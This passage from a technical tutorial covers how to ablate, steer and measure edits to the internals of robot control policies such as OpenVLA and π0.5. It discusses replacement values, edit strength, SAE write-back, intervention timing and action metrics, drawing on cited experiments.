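A value of zero may not mean "no information". In one of their tests, Guan and colleagues set several inputs to zero, including the commanded velocity and the direction of gravity. A commanded velocity of zero means the robot should stand still, and no orientation of the robot produces a gravity direction of zero. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* deals with this by choosing a neutral value for each group of actions. For the forces at the feet, it uses 125 newtons upwards on each supporting leg, since zero would remove the robot's support as well as the learned adjustment.

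Suppose a steady load changes the leaning robot's lean by −0.1 at every step, and the 0.3 unit now outputs 0.1 − 0.3x, which offsets the load as well as correcting errors. The intact loop is still x′ = 0.5x. Zeroing the unit gives x′ = 0.8x − 0.1, and the robot settles at a lean of −0.5. Replacing the output with its average near upright, 0.1, gives x′ = 0.8x, and the robot recovers. Zeroing would therefore mislead a researcher who wanted to test only the correction, because it also removes the offset for the load.

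An average fits only the states it comes from. Suppose the 0.6 unit carries the load instead, with an output of 0.1 − 0.6x. Writing its average gives x′ = 1.1x, so the lean grows. At a lean of 0.5, the hook still writes 0.1, but the intact unit would output −0.2. In a walking robot, an average over whole strides also mixes the times when a leg bears weight with the times when it swings. Separate averages for each time step avoid this only if the rollouts stay in phase, and some steps may have too little data. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes the same shortage in text, where it averages activations by token position. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average is just that prompt's own value. Similarly, the averages for late steps in a rollout come from only the few slowest runs.

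The choice of recordings also determines what an average removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with an average, or with its value on another input, deletes only information that varies across the reference data. For example, the average preserves the robot's speed if it walks at 1 m/s in every recorded run, but removes it if the runs cover many speeds.

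Resampling replaces an activation with its value on another, randomly chosen input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled option, because every value it writes has occurred naturally, and points out that it averages the *effects* of many replacements, whereas mean ablation writes one average activation. The two methods can give different results on a robot. If half the samples tip the robot forwards and half tip it backwards, it falls every time, but writing the average of those samples may leave it standing. Resampling also requires a choice of how often to draw a new value. Drawing at every step makes the activation jump between unrelated moments, while holding one draw for the whole rollout acts as a constant push.

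Values from a donor run keep their natural order, but they come from a different situation. Grant and colleagues measured how far injected activations lay from those the π0.5 expert normally produces. At one layer, the average distance was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for natural activations, and only 0.4% of injected activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones.

Flow matching adds a further difficulty. If the hook overwrites the expert's last layers with donor activations, it fixes all ten steps from noise to action chunk, and they no longer depend on the noise they started from. The result is

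donor action + (current noise − donor noise)

When Grant and colleagues reused the donor's noise in simulation, they recovered the donor's action exactly. Two fresh noise draws gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, while the action had a length of 1.03. They matched the noise on the physical robot but not in their simulated rollouts.

No replacement value always does the least damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers, zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the average. The choice of value can also change a study's conclusions. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of a small language model, a method that ablates one component at a time scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) addresses this problem by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with averages. None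 of these experiments involves feedback, but there is no reason to expect a robot policy to be less sensitive to the choice.

### The strength

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place these replacement values on a single scale. They work with language models that judge statements true or false, and they pair each statement with an opposite version. Let m be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two versions, and Δ the activation on the opposite version minus that on the original. Writing a value v then has strength

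λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Setting λ to +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the opposite statement's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on the original and 1 on the opposite, so that m = 2 and Δ = −2. Zeroing the neuron then corresponds to λ = −2, which goes further than a full swap. For most of the later components tested, the contribution changed almost linearly with λ between −1 and +1 and levelled off below −1.

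A researcher can scale an SAE feature's activation by a factor α or clamp it to a fixed value. Scaling has no effect while the feature is inactive. In the scalar loop, scaling changes the feedback gain, whereas clamping removes the unit's response to the state and adds a constant offset.

Ahmed and colleagues clamped features at every step of a rollout to a fixed multiple of their largest recorded value. In OpenVLA, this had the effect the features' names suggested for twelve of fourteen motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping random features barely moved the arm. In π0.5, however, clamping high a feature that is active when the arm is about to move in the +x direction cut the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. With random features clamped, the share was 48%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5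 encodes its decisions. A researcher therefore can't infer from a feature's correlation with a movement whether to raise or lower the feature to produce that movement.

### Writing an SAE edit back into the network

Let z = Enc(h) be the SAE code of an activation h, z′ the edited code and Dec the decoding step. The simplest procedure writes Dec(z′) in place of h. Jin and colleagues instead use a residual-preserving edit, which adds only the change:

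h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

If the edit scales one feature by α, the added vector is (α − 1)·zᵢ·dᵢ, where zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction. With α = 1 the network runs exactly as before.

Replacing h also deletes the SAE's reconstruction error, h − Dec(z), at every step, even if the researcher changes no feature. Any measured effect of the edit then includes the effect of losing that part of the activation. The residual-preserving edit avoids this problem. However, when no feature is changed, it leaves the policy intact for any SAE, even an untrained one, so researchers need a separate test of how well the SAE captures what the policy uses.

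### Reconstruction accuracy and task success

For that test, Jin and colleagues replace h with its plain reconstruction throughout the rollout and measure the success rate. They compare this rate with the variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the activation's total variance. They average the results over the four LIBERO suites.

| Site | Variance explained | Success without hook | Success with reconstruction |
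|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, an SAE that explains 99.9% of the variance leaves the policy unable to complete any task. In π0.5, SAEs that explain less of the variance do no visible harm. Variance explained weights each direction by how much it varies, regardless of its effect on the action, so the missing 0.1% can contain something the policy needs.

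Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to OpenVLA's action bins and to feedback. A small error early in the network can move an action token into a different bin, and the errors build up over later steps. Failed rollouts typically end with the arm almost still. A near-zero action leaves the next camera image almost unchanged, so the policy outputs another near-zero action and the arm stays almost still. Layer 31 is the last layer before the action output, so an error there has the least room to grow, and they use it for all their later OpenVLA experiments for this reason.

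Results from Grant and colleagues support the claim about bins. With the SAE inserted, they also got 0% success from OpenVLA at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, the continuous-action variant, averaged 80% success across its 32 layers, compared with 95% without the SAE. The two policies also differ in fine-tuning and action-chunk length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the bins.

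A hook can also break a policy that outputs continuous actions. In the π0.5 expert, Grant and colleagues averaged the activations of the 50 action tokens, passed the average through an SAE and wrote the result back to all 50 positions. Success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although R² (the variance explained) was above 0.95. Each token represents a different moment in the action chunk, so averaging erases the difference between approaching an object and gripping it. The SAE had learned to reconstruct the average, so a high R² could not reveal that loss.

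The effect of pooling varies widely between policies:

| Policy | No SAE | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

X-VLA does better with pooling, while the choice makes little difference for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. The number of active features also matters. With 32 active features per token, π0.5 succeeded in 27–63% of rollouts, depending on the suite and layer. With 128, it succeeded in 70–97%. Even Jin's and Grant's SAEs for the same π0.5 expert, both with 64 active features, gave different success rates, so fidelity has to be measured for the particular SAE in use.

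Grant and colleagues then repeated the pooled test with a residual write-back, which adds the SAE's change to the original activations. Success rose from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T N1.5 and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. They say the choice of write-back makes no difference to an SAE that works on each token. This suggests that in the repeated test they add the error in the reconstructed average to every position, which would preserve the differences between positions. Each result comes from a single matched setting, and X-VLA's 3.3% is far below its 80.4% average over all layers. They have no such result for π0.5, so its collapse may or may not depend on the write-back.

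### Zeroing single features

With the residual-preserving edit, Jin and colleagues zeroed one feature at a time for whole rollouts (edits in shorter windows did less damage on average). They ranked the features in three ways. The event-aligned ranking favours features whose activation changes at recurring moments, such as a grasp or a release. The other two favour features with a high average activation, near those moments or over the whole task. For comparison, they also zeroed random features that fire at least sometimes. The table gives the success rate after zeroing, averaged over the top five features in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5.

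| Site | No edit | Event-aligned | High near events | High over task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
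| π0.5 expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, intervening on the event-aligned features lowers performance by 19.2 points, compared with only about four points for highly active features and none for random features. So the timing of a feature's activity, and not just its strength, helps identify the features that matter in this model. Three of the five event-aligned features account for nearly all of the drop.

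Removing any one feature from the backbone of π0.5 has little effect, but that doesn't mean the robot can do without the backbone. When Jin and colleagues zeroed 16 random features together at layer 0, success on one suite fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same edit at layer 16 changed success by at most about two percentage points on any suite. An edit to a later backbone layer can alter fewer of the keys and values that the expert reads.

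In the action expert, zeroing almost any highly ranked feature stops the robot from completing its task. The random features show that this is not true of every feature, but their averages obscure large differences. At layer 11, zeroing each of the three random features changed success by −24.9, −0.4 and +1.1 points, so one feature accounts for the entire average drop of 8.1 points. The random features also do not control for the size of the edit, because zeroing a strongly active feature removes a larger vector than zeroing a weakly active one. This is a reason to add norm-matched controls.

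### Why a saturated edit cannot rank features

In the expert, success is at or near 0% for all three rankings, so the table cannot show which ranking best identifies the important features.

In the original leaning robot, without the load, zeroing the 0.6 unit and zeroing both units each score 0% because the robot falls either way, although zeroing both does more damage. Scaling the units' outputs down instead of zeroing them reveals the difference. If the 0.6 unit keeps a share α of its output, the loop's factor is 1.1 − 0.6α, and the robot recovers when α is above 1/6, or about 0.17. If both units keep a share α, the factor is 1.4 − 0.9α, and the robot recovers when α is above 4/9, or about 0.44. At α = 0.3, the robot stays standing only if the 0.6 unit alone is scaled.

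In the same example, the factor changes smoothly with α, but the outcome flips where the factor crosses 1, so a sweep over strengths can look like a switch. When Jin and colleagues swept α from 0 to 1 in the π0.5 expert, success rose from collapse to normal at every layer they tested, mostly within a narrow band of α. In a separate test on a task where the arm puts a bowl on a stove, zeroing one feature gave 0 successes in 30 rollouts, while halving it gave 29 in 30. Steep transitions also occur in locomotion. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), a simulated rat keeps trotting as the researchers scale down part of its neural circuit to about 0.35 of normal, and switches to bounding by about 0.1.

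A useful strength for comparing features therefore lies inside the transition. In a later experiment, Jin and colleagues scaled features at layer 11 of the expert to 0.7 instead of zero, and success fell from about 96% to 71%, which leaves room to detect both higher and lower success rates. On a physical robot, a steep curve is also a safety problem, because a slightly stronger edit can make the arm unstable when a weaker one changed its motion only a little.

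### An acceptance check

These tests come before any interpretation of an ablation:

1. **Write the activation back unchanged.** With the same seeds, the actions should match those of the policy without a hook. Grant and colleagues checked for a cosine similarity of 1.0. That measure ignores length, so it is worth comparing the action values too.
2. **Write a large change and confirm that the action responds.** A hook at a site with no effect on the action passes the first test.
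3. **For an SAE, run rollouts with the plain reconstruction.** Compare the success rate with that of the unedited policy from the same starting states. If it drops sharply, residual-preserving edits can still show that a feature matters, but a null result is inconclusive because the behaviour may depend on what the SAE misses.
4. **Try several strengths on a few selected and random features.** Choose one at which success is neither near zero nor unchanged. If no strength changes the success rate, the site may have too little reach, or the outcome may be too coarse.
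5. **Repeat the main edit with a second replacement value.** If zero and a suitable average lead to different conclusions, the result depends on the value written as well as on the component removed.

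## Choose when and for how long to intervene

After choosing the edit, a researcher has to decide which policy calls it applies to. The table lists four schedules and illustrates each with the leaning robot, which starts at a lean of 0.01 radians and has its 0.6 unit zeroed.

| Schedule | Calls edited | Result in the leaning robot | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step probe | One, at a recorded state, without executing the action | The action changes by 0.006 | The direct effect on one action |
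| Pulse | One or a few, during a rollout | The lean reaches 0.011, then halves at each step | How the intact policy recovers from a brief error |
| Window | A stretch around an event, here 8 steps | The lean reaches 0.021, then halves at each step | Whether the unit matters during that stretch |
| Held edit | All of them | The robot falls at step 49 | Whether the robot can manage without the unit |

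Suppose a shove has brought the lean to 0.5 radians just as the 8-step window opens. The intact policy would recover. With the unit zeroed, the lean grows by 10% per step and passes 1 radian on the eighth step, so the robot falls. The same edit of the same length did no harm while the robot stood quietly, so the result of a window experiment depends on what is happening to the robot at the time.

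Even a held edit tests a component only in the situations the rollout contains. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024) describes a simulated four-legged robot with a recurrent controller. When the researchers held all its recurrent neurons at their average values, the robot still walked, at 1.6 m/s instead of the commanded 2.0. But when they held just seven of the memory cells at their averages and shoved the robot sideways, its recovery rate fell from 100% to 3%. The memory would have seemed to matter only for speed if they had tested the robot on flat ground without shoves.

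### One-step probes of the fly-inspired humanoid

Guan and colleagues used a one-step probe and a held edit on their walking controller. This controller takes a depth image, a 36-by-32 grid of distances, in addition to the 82 numbers about the body and the command. A separate branch with its own memory of 256 values processes the image and passes 128 numbers to the main recurrent network.

The researchers took 21 unedited runs and saved the controller's inputs and memories at every 50th call, or once a second, which gave 252 states. At each state they tried six substitutions, one at a time. Three replaced the depth image with an artificial pattern. The other three zeroed the depth branch's memory, the main memory, and the 82 body and command inputs, respectively. They measured the largest change in any of the 15 outputs.

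Zeroing the main memory changed the action by a median of 2.436, excluding the 21 starting states, where that memory is already empty. Zeroing the body and command inputs changed it by 1.507. The software multiplies each output by 0.25 to get a joint angle, so these changes are about 35 and 22 degrees at the most affected joint. Using the three depth patterns or zeroing the branch memory did not change the action at any of the 252 states.

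This result is exactly zero because the main network was receiving nothing from the branch, so an edit had nothing to remove. The branch's 128 outputs pass through a function that turns negative values into zero, and in the logs all of them were zero in each of the 37,785 policy calls of the unedited rollouts.

However, the depth input in these rollouts was a constant, synthetic array, so the branch never received an image of the stairs or slopes in front of the robot. The probes therefore show only that the branch is inactive under a constant depth input, not that depth is useless for walking or that the branch would stay inactive with a working camera. The artificial patterns are a weak test of how the branch would respond to real images, because each lasted for a single call and the branch's memory may need many frames to respond. A better test would supply rendered depth images throughout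 a rollout on stairs and check whether the branch's outputs become nonzero. Ablating the branch would be informative only if they did. The rollouts do show that this controller can cross most of the tested terrain without depth information, since it succeeded in 61 of 63 conditions.

The 1,512 edited calls used about as much network computation as two and a half full rollouts and needed no additional physics simulation, so probes are useful for screening many components. But a probe that records only the action can miss an edit that affects memory first. Recording the next memory state as well requires no extra computation.

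### Resetting the memory before every call

The held edit, a memory reset, cut success from 19 of 21 conditions to none. Every run ended after 57 to 65 calls, or 1.14 to 1.30 seconds. Both the probe and the held edit indicate that the controller depends on this memory. The memory had a larger probe effect than the body and command inputs, but we can't conclude that it matters more, because the researchers ran no rollouts with those inputs zeroed.

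The held reset also does more than erase the past. The controller updates its memory h by the rule

h′ = (1 − α)·h + α·ReLU(hW + uB + b)

where u is the encoded input, W, B and b are learned, and ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. Each memory value has its own α, between 0.15 and 0.71. If h is zero before every call, the rule reduces to

h′ = α·ReLU(uB + b)

Each value then reaches only 15% to 71% of the level that a steady input would eventually produce before the next reset returns it to zero, so the held reset in effect keeps the controller in the first instant of its start-up. The joints receive commands computed from these reduced values throughout the run.

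A single reset in mid-stride would better test whether the robot needs its stored history. If we ignore interactions among memory values, even the slowest value would recover 96% of its loss within 20 calls, or 0.4 seconds. Guan and colleagues did not run this test, and the result of the held intervention cannot show whether the robot would stay upright for that long.

### Pulses and the phase of the gait

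In a 2023 experiment, Rush and colleagues applied pulses to the recurrent controller of a quadruped walking at 2 m/s, pushing its 256 recurrent values once in each of three trials. Two of the pushes were identical except that they came at different points in the gait cycle. Both pointed along the first principal component, the direction in which these values vary most during walking. The push that was along the values' motion at that moment shifted the gait, while the one across their motion did almost nothing. A third push, along the fourth component, also did very little.

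The activity recovered within half a gait cycle, about 0.2 seconds at this speed, and the robot kept walking in all three trials. Because each condition was tested only once and with sensor noise switched off, this is an illustration, not an estimate of how often such shifts occur.

*Using Perturbations to Probe the Neural Control of Rhythmic Movements* (Kiemel, Logan and Jeka, 2016) explains how the activity can return to normal while the gait stays shifted. It models steady walking as a limit cycle, a self-sustaining rhythm that the system returns to after a small disturbance. A brief push produces a transient response that dies away and a change of phase that persists.

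For example, suppose the memory is a point that travels around a circle of radius 1 every 22 policy calls, and any error in the radius halves at each call. An outward push of 0.1 shrinks to 0.003 within five calls. A push of 0.1 along the circle moves the point ahead by 0.1 radians, or about 7 milliseconds of walking. Nothing corrects this shift, because the point can continue its cycle equally well from any position on the circle. An outside rhythm would correct it. Kiemel and colleagues treat walking in time with a metronome as a system whose response has only the transient part. Some locomotion policies receive a clock signal as an input, and we expect a pulse to leave no lasting shift in those policies.

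For a person standing still, the response to a small push depends only on the time since the push. For someone walking, it also depends on the phase of the stride when the push came, so Kiemel and colleagues estimate a separate response for each phase. *Variational and phase response analysis for limit cycles with hard boundaries* (2022) studied a model of a rhythmic movement driven by two opposing muscles and found that extra activation of one muscle delays the cycle at some phases and advances it at others. The model was insensitive to small pushes on its neurons most of the time, but very sensitive in a few short intervals.

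The effect of a physical push also depends on its timing. The most robust controller in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* recovered from a sideways shove in 98% of trials if the shove came at the start of the gait cycle, and in 5% if it came 200 milliseconds later. Its average recovery rate over the cycle, for a shove of 3.5 times body weight, was 54%, which is far from the rate at either moment.

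Timing within the cycle is part of the treatment, just like the direction and size of the edit. A pulse at step 200 hits different phases in different rollouts, so the average may hide opposite effects. A null result at one phase is also little evidence about the others. It is better to trigger the pulse from a physical event, such as a foot touching the ground, repeat it at several delays that together cover the stride, and report each delay separately.

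### Windows around the end of a manipulation task

Manipulation tasks have stages, such as reaching, grasping and releasing, rather than a gait cycle. To test whether the timing of an edit matters, Jin and colleagues zeroed SAE features in layer 17 of the π0.5 action expert. They used 12 LIBERO tasks, with 15 starting states and one top-ranked feature per task. They set the time windows for the edits in advance, based on a successful unedited rollout from the same starting state.

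| Feature zeroed | When | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | Final 10 steps of the reference rollout | 83.9% |
| Top-ranked | Final 30 steps | 71.1% |
| Top-ranked | An earlier 30 steps | 58.3% |
| Top-ranked | Whole rollout | 16.7% |
| Random | Final 30 steps | 91.7% |

The cleanest comparison is within the final 30 steps, where zeroing the top-ranked feature lowers success by 20.6 points more than zeroing a random one. The other windows have no random control of their own. Zero-out experiments on the same layer provide indirect evidence for the held edit, since zeroing random features there left success at 89.3%.

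Jin and colleagues chose starting states where the unedited policy had succeeded, so some of the decline may come from simply running the policy again. The policy succeeds in about 96% of its rollouts overall, so if its failures were due to chance and not to difficult starts, a second unedited run from the chosen starts would succeed about 96% of the time instead of 100%. Rerun noise can be larger. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that a meaningless last-digit edit changed 11.9% of paired outcomes on one memory task. The window test has no unedited rerun, so we don't know how much of the random feature's 8.3-point shortfall the edit caused. Most of that shortfall comes from a single task, where only 4 of the 15 runs succeeded.

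Intervening in the earlier window does more damage than intervening in the final one, but Jin and colleagues placed the earlier window where the feature was most active. The two interventions therefore differ in size as well as timing, so the result doesn't show that the earlier stage is more important. Results also varied by task, with the earlier intervention doing more damage in six tasks, the final one doing more in two, and the two tying in four. To isolate timing, a researcher would need to match the size of the edit across windows and run a random control in each one.

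The held edit's effect was uniform within each task. Its 16.7% average comes from ten tasks at 0% and two at 100%. In those two tasks, editing the top-ranked feature made no difference under any schedule, so a feature can rank highly and still be unnecessary for a particular task.

An edited robot often falls behind the reference run, so a window covering the reference's last 30 steps may end long before the edited run does. In one of Jin's examples from the same layer, the unedited robot finished in 97 steps and the time limit was 220. Stopping the edit at step 97 would have left the unedited policy 123 steps to try again.

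Action chunking also affects timing, because the hook can only make an edit when the policy runs. If the robot executes 25 actions per call, a 10-step window placed at random contains a policy call only 40% of the time. When it does contain one, the edited actions can continue well past the end of the window. Windows should therefore start and end at policy calls, and the researcher should report how many calls the hook edited.

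Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, offer a good model for defining the event. They fix the triggering rule before the experiment, independently of the outcome, and count rollouts that never reach the event. They also specify the time of the edit separately from the period over which they measure its effect, because the effect of editing memory at one call may not appear until much later.

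### Timing an edit by the policy's own activity

The best time to apply an edit may differ between rollouts. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of one SAE feature's direction to the activations of π0.5 to improve its success rate. It records how the feature rises and falls in a few successful and failed rollouts. During a new rollout, it applies the edit only when the feature's history is long enough to judge and resembles those from the failed rollouts more than those from the successful ones.

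On eight simulated tasks with 200 runs each, the unedited policy succeeded in 23.6% of runs. The success rate was 22.4% when the edit was allowed at every decision, and 24.6% and 24.9% with fixed delays of 10 and 20 decisions. These differences from the unedited policy are about what one would expect from chance. When the feature's history determined the timing of the edit, the success rate was 36.1%.

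A researcher who tried only the always-on version would have concluded that steering this feature does nothing. The experiment does not show why timing helps, because the rule depends on both the stage of the task and how well the current attempt is going, and it also changes how many calls are edited.

The strength of an intervention can also vary during a rollout. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes steering a robot arm to move faster in cluttered scenes. Strong, constant steering kept the arm fast but made it fail much more often. A controller that reduced the steering when speed became harmful gave a better trade-off between speed and success.

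### Which schedule to run first

In simulation, it makes sense to start with the unedited rollouts and plot when the component is active. This would have exposed the humanoid's silent depth branch before any edit. Next, one-step probes at states spread over the gait cycle or the stages of the task can screen components and confirm that the edit reaches the action. A held edit at moderate strength then shows whether the component matters over the whole task. Edits limited to shorter windows can narrow down when it matters, and pulses at several phases can measure how the robot recovers. On a physical robot, the held edit should come last, because a brief pulse gives the arm or legs less time to build up a dangerous motion.

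The schedules will often disagree, and the way they disagree suggests what to test next.

If the probe changes the action but the held edit does not change the outcome, feedback may be correcting the error, or the change may not matter for the task. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, swapping the robot's memory changed every action, but the robot chose the same branch of the task with either memory.

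If an edit has no effect in a one-action probe but causes failure when held during a rollout, it may work through the policy's memory, which the probe does not measure, or it may matter only in states that the recordings do not include. Probing again at states from the edited rollouts, and recording the policy's next memory state, can distinguish these explanations.

**The held edit causes failure, but no window does.** Small errors may need a long time to accumulate. The leaning robot, for example, recovers from any window shorter than 49 steps that starts from quiet standing. The windows may also have missed the critical moment. Lengthening a window step by step tests the first explanation, and moving a fixed-length window tests the second.

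An edit applied only during a window may have an effect even when the same edit held for the whole rollout has none. The edit may help at one stage and harm at another, so its effects cancel over the rollout. The policy may also adjust to a constant push, as a controller with integral action does, but not to one that suddenly starts or stops. Switching the held edit on gradually would remove the sudden start, and using a separate window for each stage would reveal any effects of opposite sign.

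## Choose what to measure when actions are continuous

The difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits works as a score because both logits are on the same scale and one of the two cities is correct. Robot actions have no equivalent score because their coordinates have different units, the same error can be harmless in one place and make the task fail in another, and many different action sequences can complete a task.

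The cosine between two actions can change with the units used, even though the robot does the same thing. For example, an action may have two coordinates, a forward movement and a gripper command, where +1 closes the gripper and −1 opens it. The unedited policy moves 100 mm and closes the gripper, while the edited policy moves 100 mm and opens it. The cosine of the two actions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In millimetres, the actions are (100, 1) and (100, −1), and their cosine is 0.9998. In metres, they are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their cosine is −0.98.

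Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training data removes the dependence on units. But each coordinate's weight then depends on how much it usually varies, which may have little to do with how much it matters. *Imagination Needs the Right History* (2026), a study of robot arms with dexterous hands, points out that feedback may correct an arm error of 4 mm but amplify a hand error of 0.2 degrees.

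Cosine similarity can mislead even when all the coordinates share a unit. Suppose a gripper is 100 mm from a drawer handle and must arrive within 5 mm of the handle's centre line. The unedited action moves the gripper 100 mm straight forward, and the edited action adds 6 mm sideways. The cosine similarity between the two actions is 0.998, but the edited action makes the gripper miss. In the middle of a long reach, the same 6 mm would usually do no harm, because the policy could correct it on its next call.

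Suppose the hand must reach a point 60 mm ahead, with an obstacle halfway. Both policies reach the point, but the unedited one passes the obstacle on the left and the edited one passes it on the right.

| Task | Unedited actions (mm) | Edited actions (mm) | Cosine | Distance | Edited result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a handle | (100, 0) | (100, 6) | 0.998 | 6 mm | Misses |
| Pass an obstacle | (30, 40), then (30, −40) | (30, −40), then (30, 40) | −0.28 | 113 mm | Succeeds |

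Both cosine and distance rate the harmless edit as far worse than the harmful one.

### The candidate measures

| Measure | How to compute it | Requires running the edited policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Action distance or cosine | Compare the edited and unedited actions at the same state | No |
| Gradient of an action coordinate | Find how fast the coordinate changes with the activation | No |
| Change in estimated value | Subtract a learned estimate of the unedited action's expected return from that of the edited action | No |
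| Path deviation | Average the distance between the robot's positions in an edited and an unedited rollout | Yes |
| Physical quantity | Measure speed, lift height, gait phase or time to fall | Yes |
| Success rate | Count the rollouts that meet the task's criterion | Yes |

### Distances between actions

An action distance takes little compute and shows whether an edit affects the output, but not whether the action changed in the intended direction. *STAGE* (2026) patched layer 16 of OpenVLA in 100 examples, using activations from a donor prompt with a different target. The patch moved the action by 1.135 on average, nearly as far as the 1.290 between the unpatched actions for the two prompts. But the patched action was on average 1.344 from the donor prompt's action, so it was no closer than before the patch. It moved towards that action in only 37% of the examples.

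If the experiment has a target action, a recovery score is more informative than the raw distance:

recovery = 1 − distance(patched, target) / distance(original, target)

This score is 0 if the patch brings the action no closer to the target and 1 if it reproduces the target. The average distances from *STAGE* give a score of −0.04. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar score with a threshold of 0.50. The score still depends on the units and treats the target action as the only right answer.

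Several experiments show that action error is only loosely related to success. They compare trained policies with human demonstrations rather than edited policies with unedited ones, but they use a similar error measure. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, scored 82 checkpoints on held-out demonstrations and ran them 930 times on a real arm. Across the five model lines trained on 200 demonstrations, lower error went with *lower* success, partly because some policies were scored over 24 future steps and others over up to 100. The model line with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts the arm never left its rest pose, a failure that cannot appear in recordings where the demonstrator always moves. A one-step probe could similarly miss an edit that stops the arm from starting, so the probed states should include the first moments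 of a rollout.

In *WorldToken* (2026), policies with lower error generally succeeded more often across a set of 50, but error did not reliably rank checkpoints of similar quality. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared 67 offline measures with about 1,700 real-robot trials of policies that pick up and insert a cable connector. Only five measures reliably tracked insertion success, and only among 21 checkpoints of one policy family. All five describe how short and smooth the predicted path is. None of the 67 tracked the pick rate, plausibly because grasps fail at first contact, which replayed observations do not reproduce.

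Action error is more useful when measured where precision matters. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) restricts it to parts of the task such as grasping, insertion and fine alignment. It also allows small shifts in time when matching predicted to demonstrated actions, so that closing the gripper a moment early does not count as a large error. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 is a perfect ranking. For a one-step probe, this suggests reporting results for states just before contact separately from those for states in free space.

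### Gradients and attribution

Patching components one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation:

effect ≈ (donor activation − current activation) · ∂y/∂(activation)

Here y is a single number computed from the output. In a language model it can be the logit difference, but for a robot the researcher has to choose which number to compute.

One option is to measure a single coordinate of the action. Ahmed and colleagues computed the gradient of π0.5's action back through the flow steps that generate it. All nine SAE features they tested that predicted a decision, such as moving along +x or closing the gripper, pointed against the gradient for that decision, as did four directions trained directly on labels. This helps explain the reversal they found when clamping features. When they instead clamped a feature that pointed along the gradient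 for +x, the share of steps in that direction rose from 36% to 100%, compared with 22% for random features. The gradient had correctly predicted the direction of motion, but task success fell from 100% to zero.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* uses the flow-matching loss for y. This is the squared difference between the direction v that the network outputs and the direction A − ε from the noise to the demonstrated chunk. It covers the whole chunk, so the experimenter does not need to pick a coordinate. But the demonstration stays the same when the instruction changes. If the experimenter swaps "left" for "right" and the policy correctly goes right, this still counts as an error. The loss can also be a poor guide to the quality of the final action. In Cowling's diffusion and flow policies, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training,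 while the error of the actions they produced fell by up to 29%.

The gradient also gives only a linear approximation of a patch's effect. In the same study of instructions, its estimates correlated with the effects of real patches at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but at only 0.089 in π0.5. For some layers of π0.5, the estimate was close to zero when the real patch had a strong negative effect. A researcher should therefore check a sample of gradient estimates against real patches in the same policy before using the gradient to screen components.

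A gradient can in principle target the outcome of a run. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a study of language models, derives the gradient of expected return with respect to an activation. This gradient averages, over many runs, how the activation changes the log-probability of each action taken, weighted by how well the run turned out. Computing it for a robot would require rollouts of the unedited policy and a probability for each action, but flow-matching policies do not directly provide those probabilities. The gradient would also describe only the effects of small edits.

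### Changes in estimated value

A value estimate puts all action coordinates on one scale, expected return. Using Q, the expected return from the performance difference lemma, the measure is

Q(s, edited action) − Q(s, unedited action)

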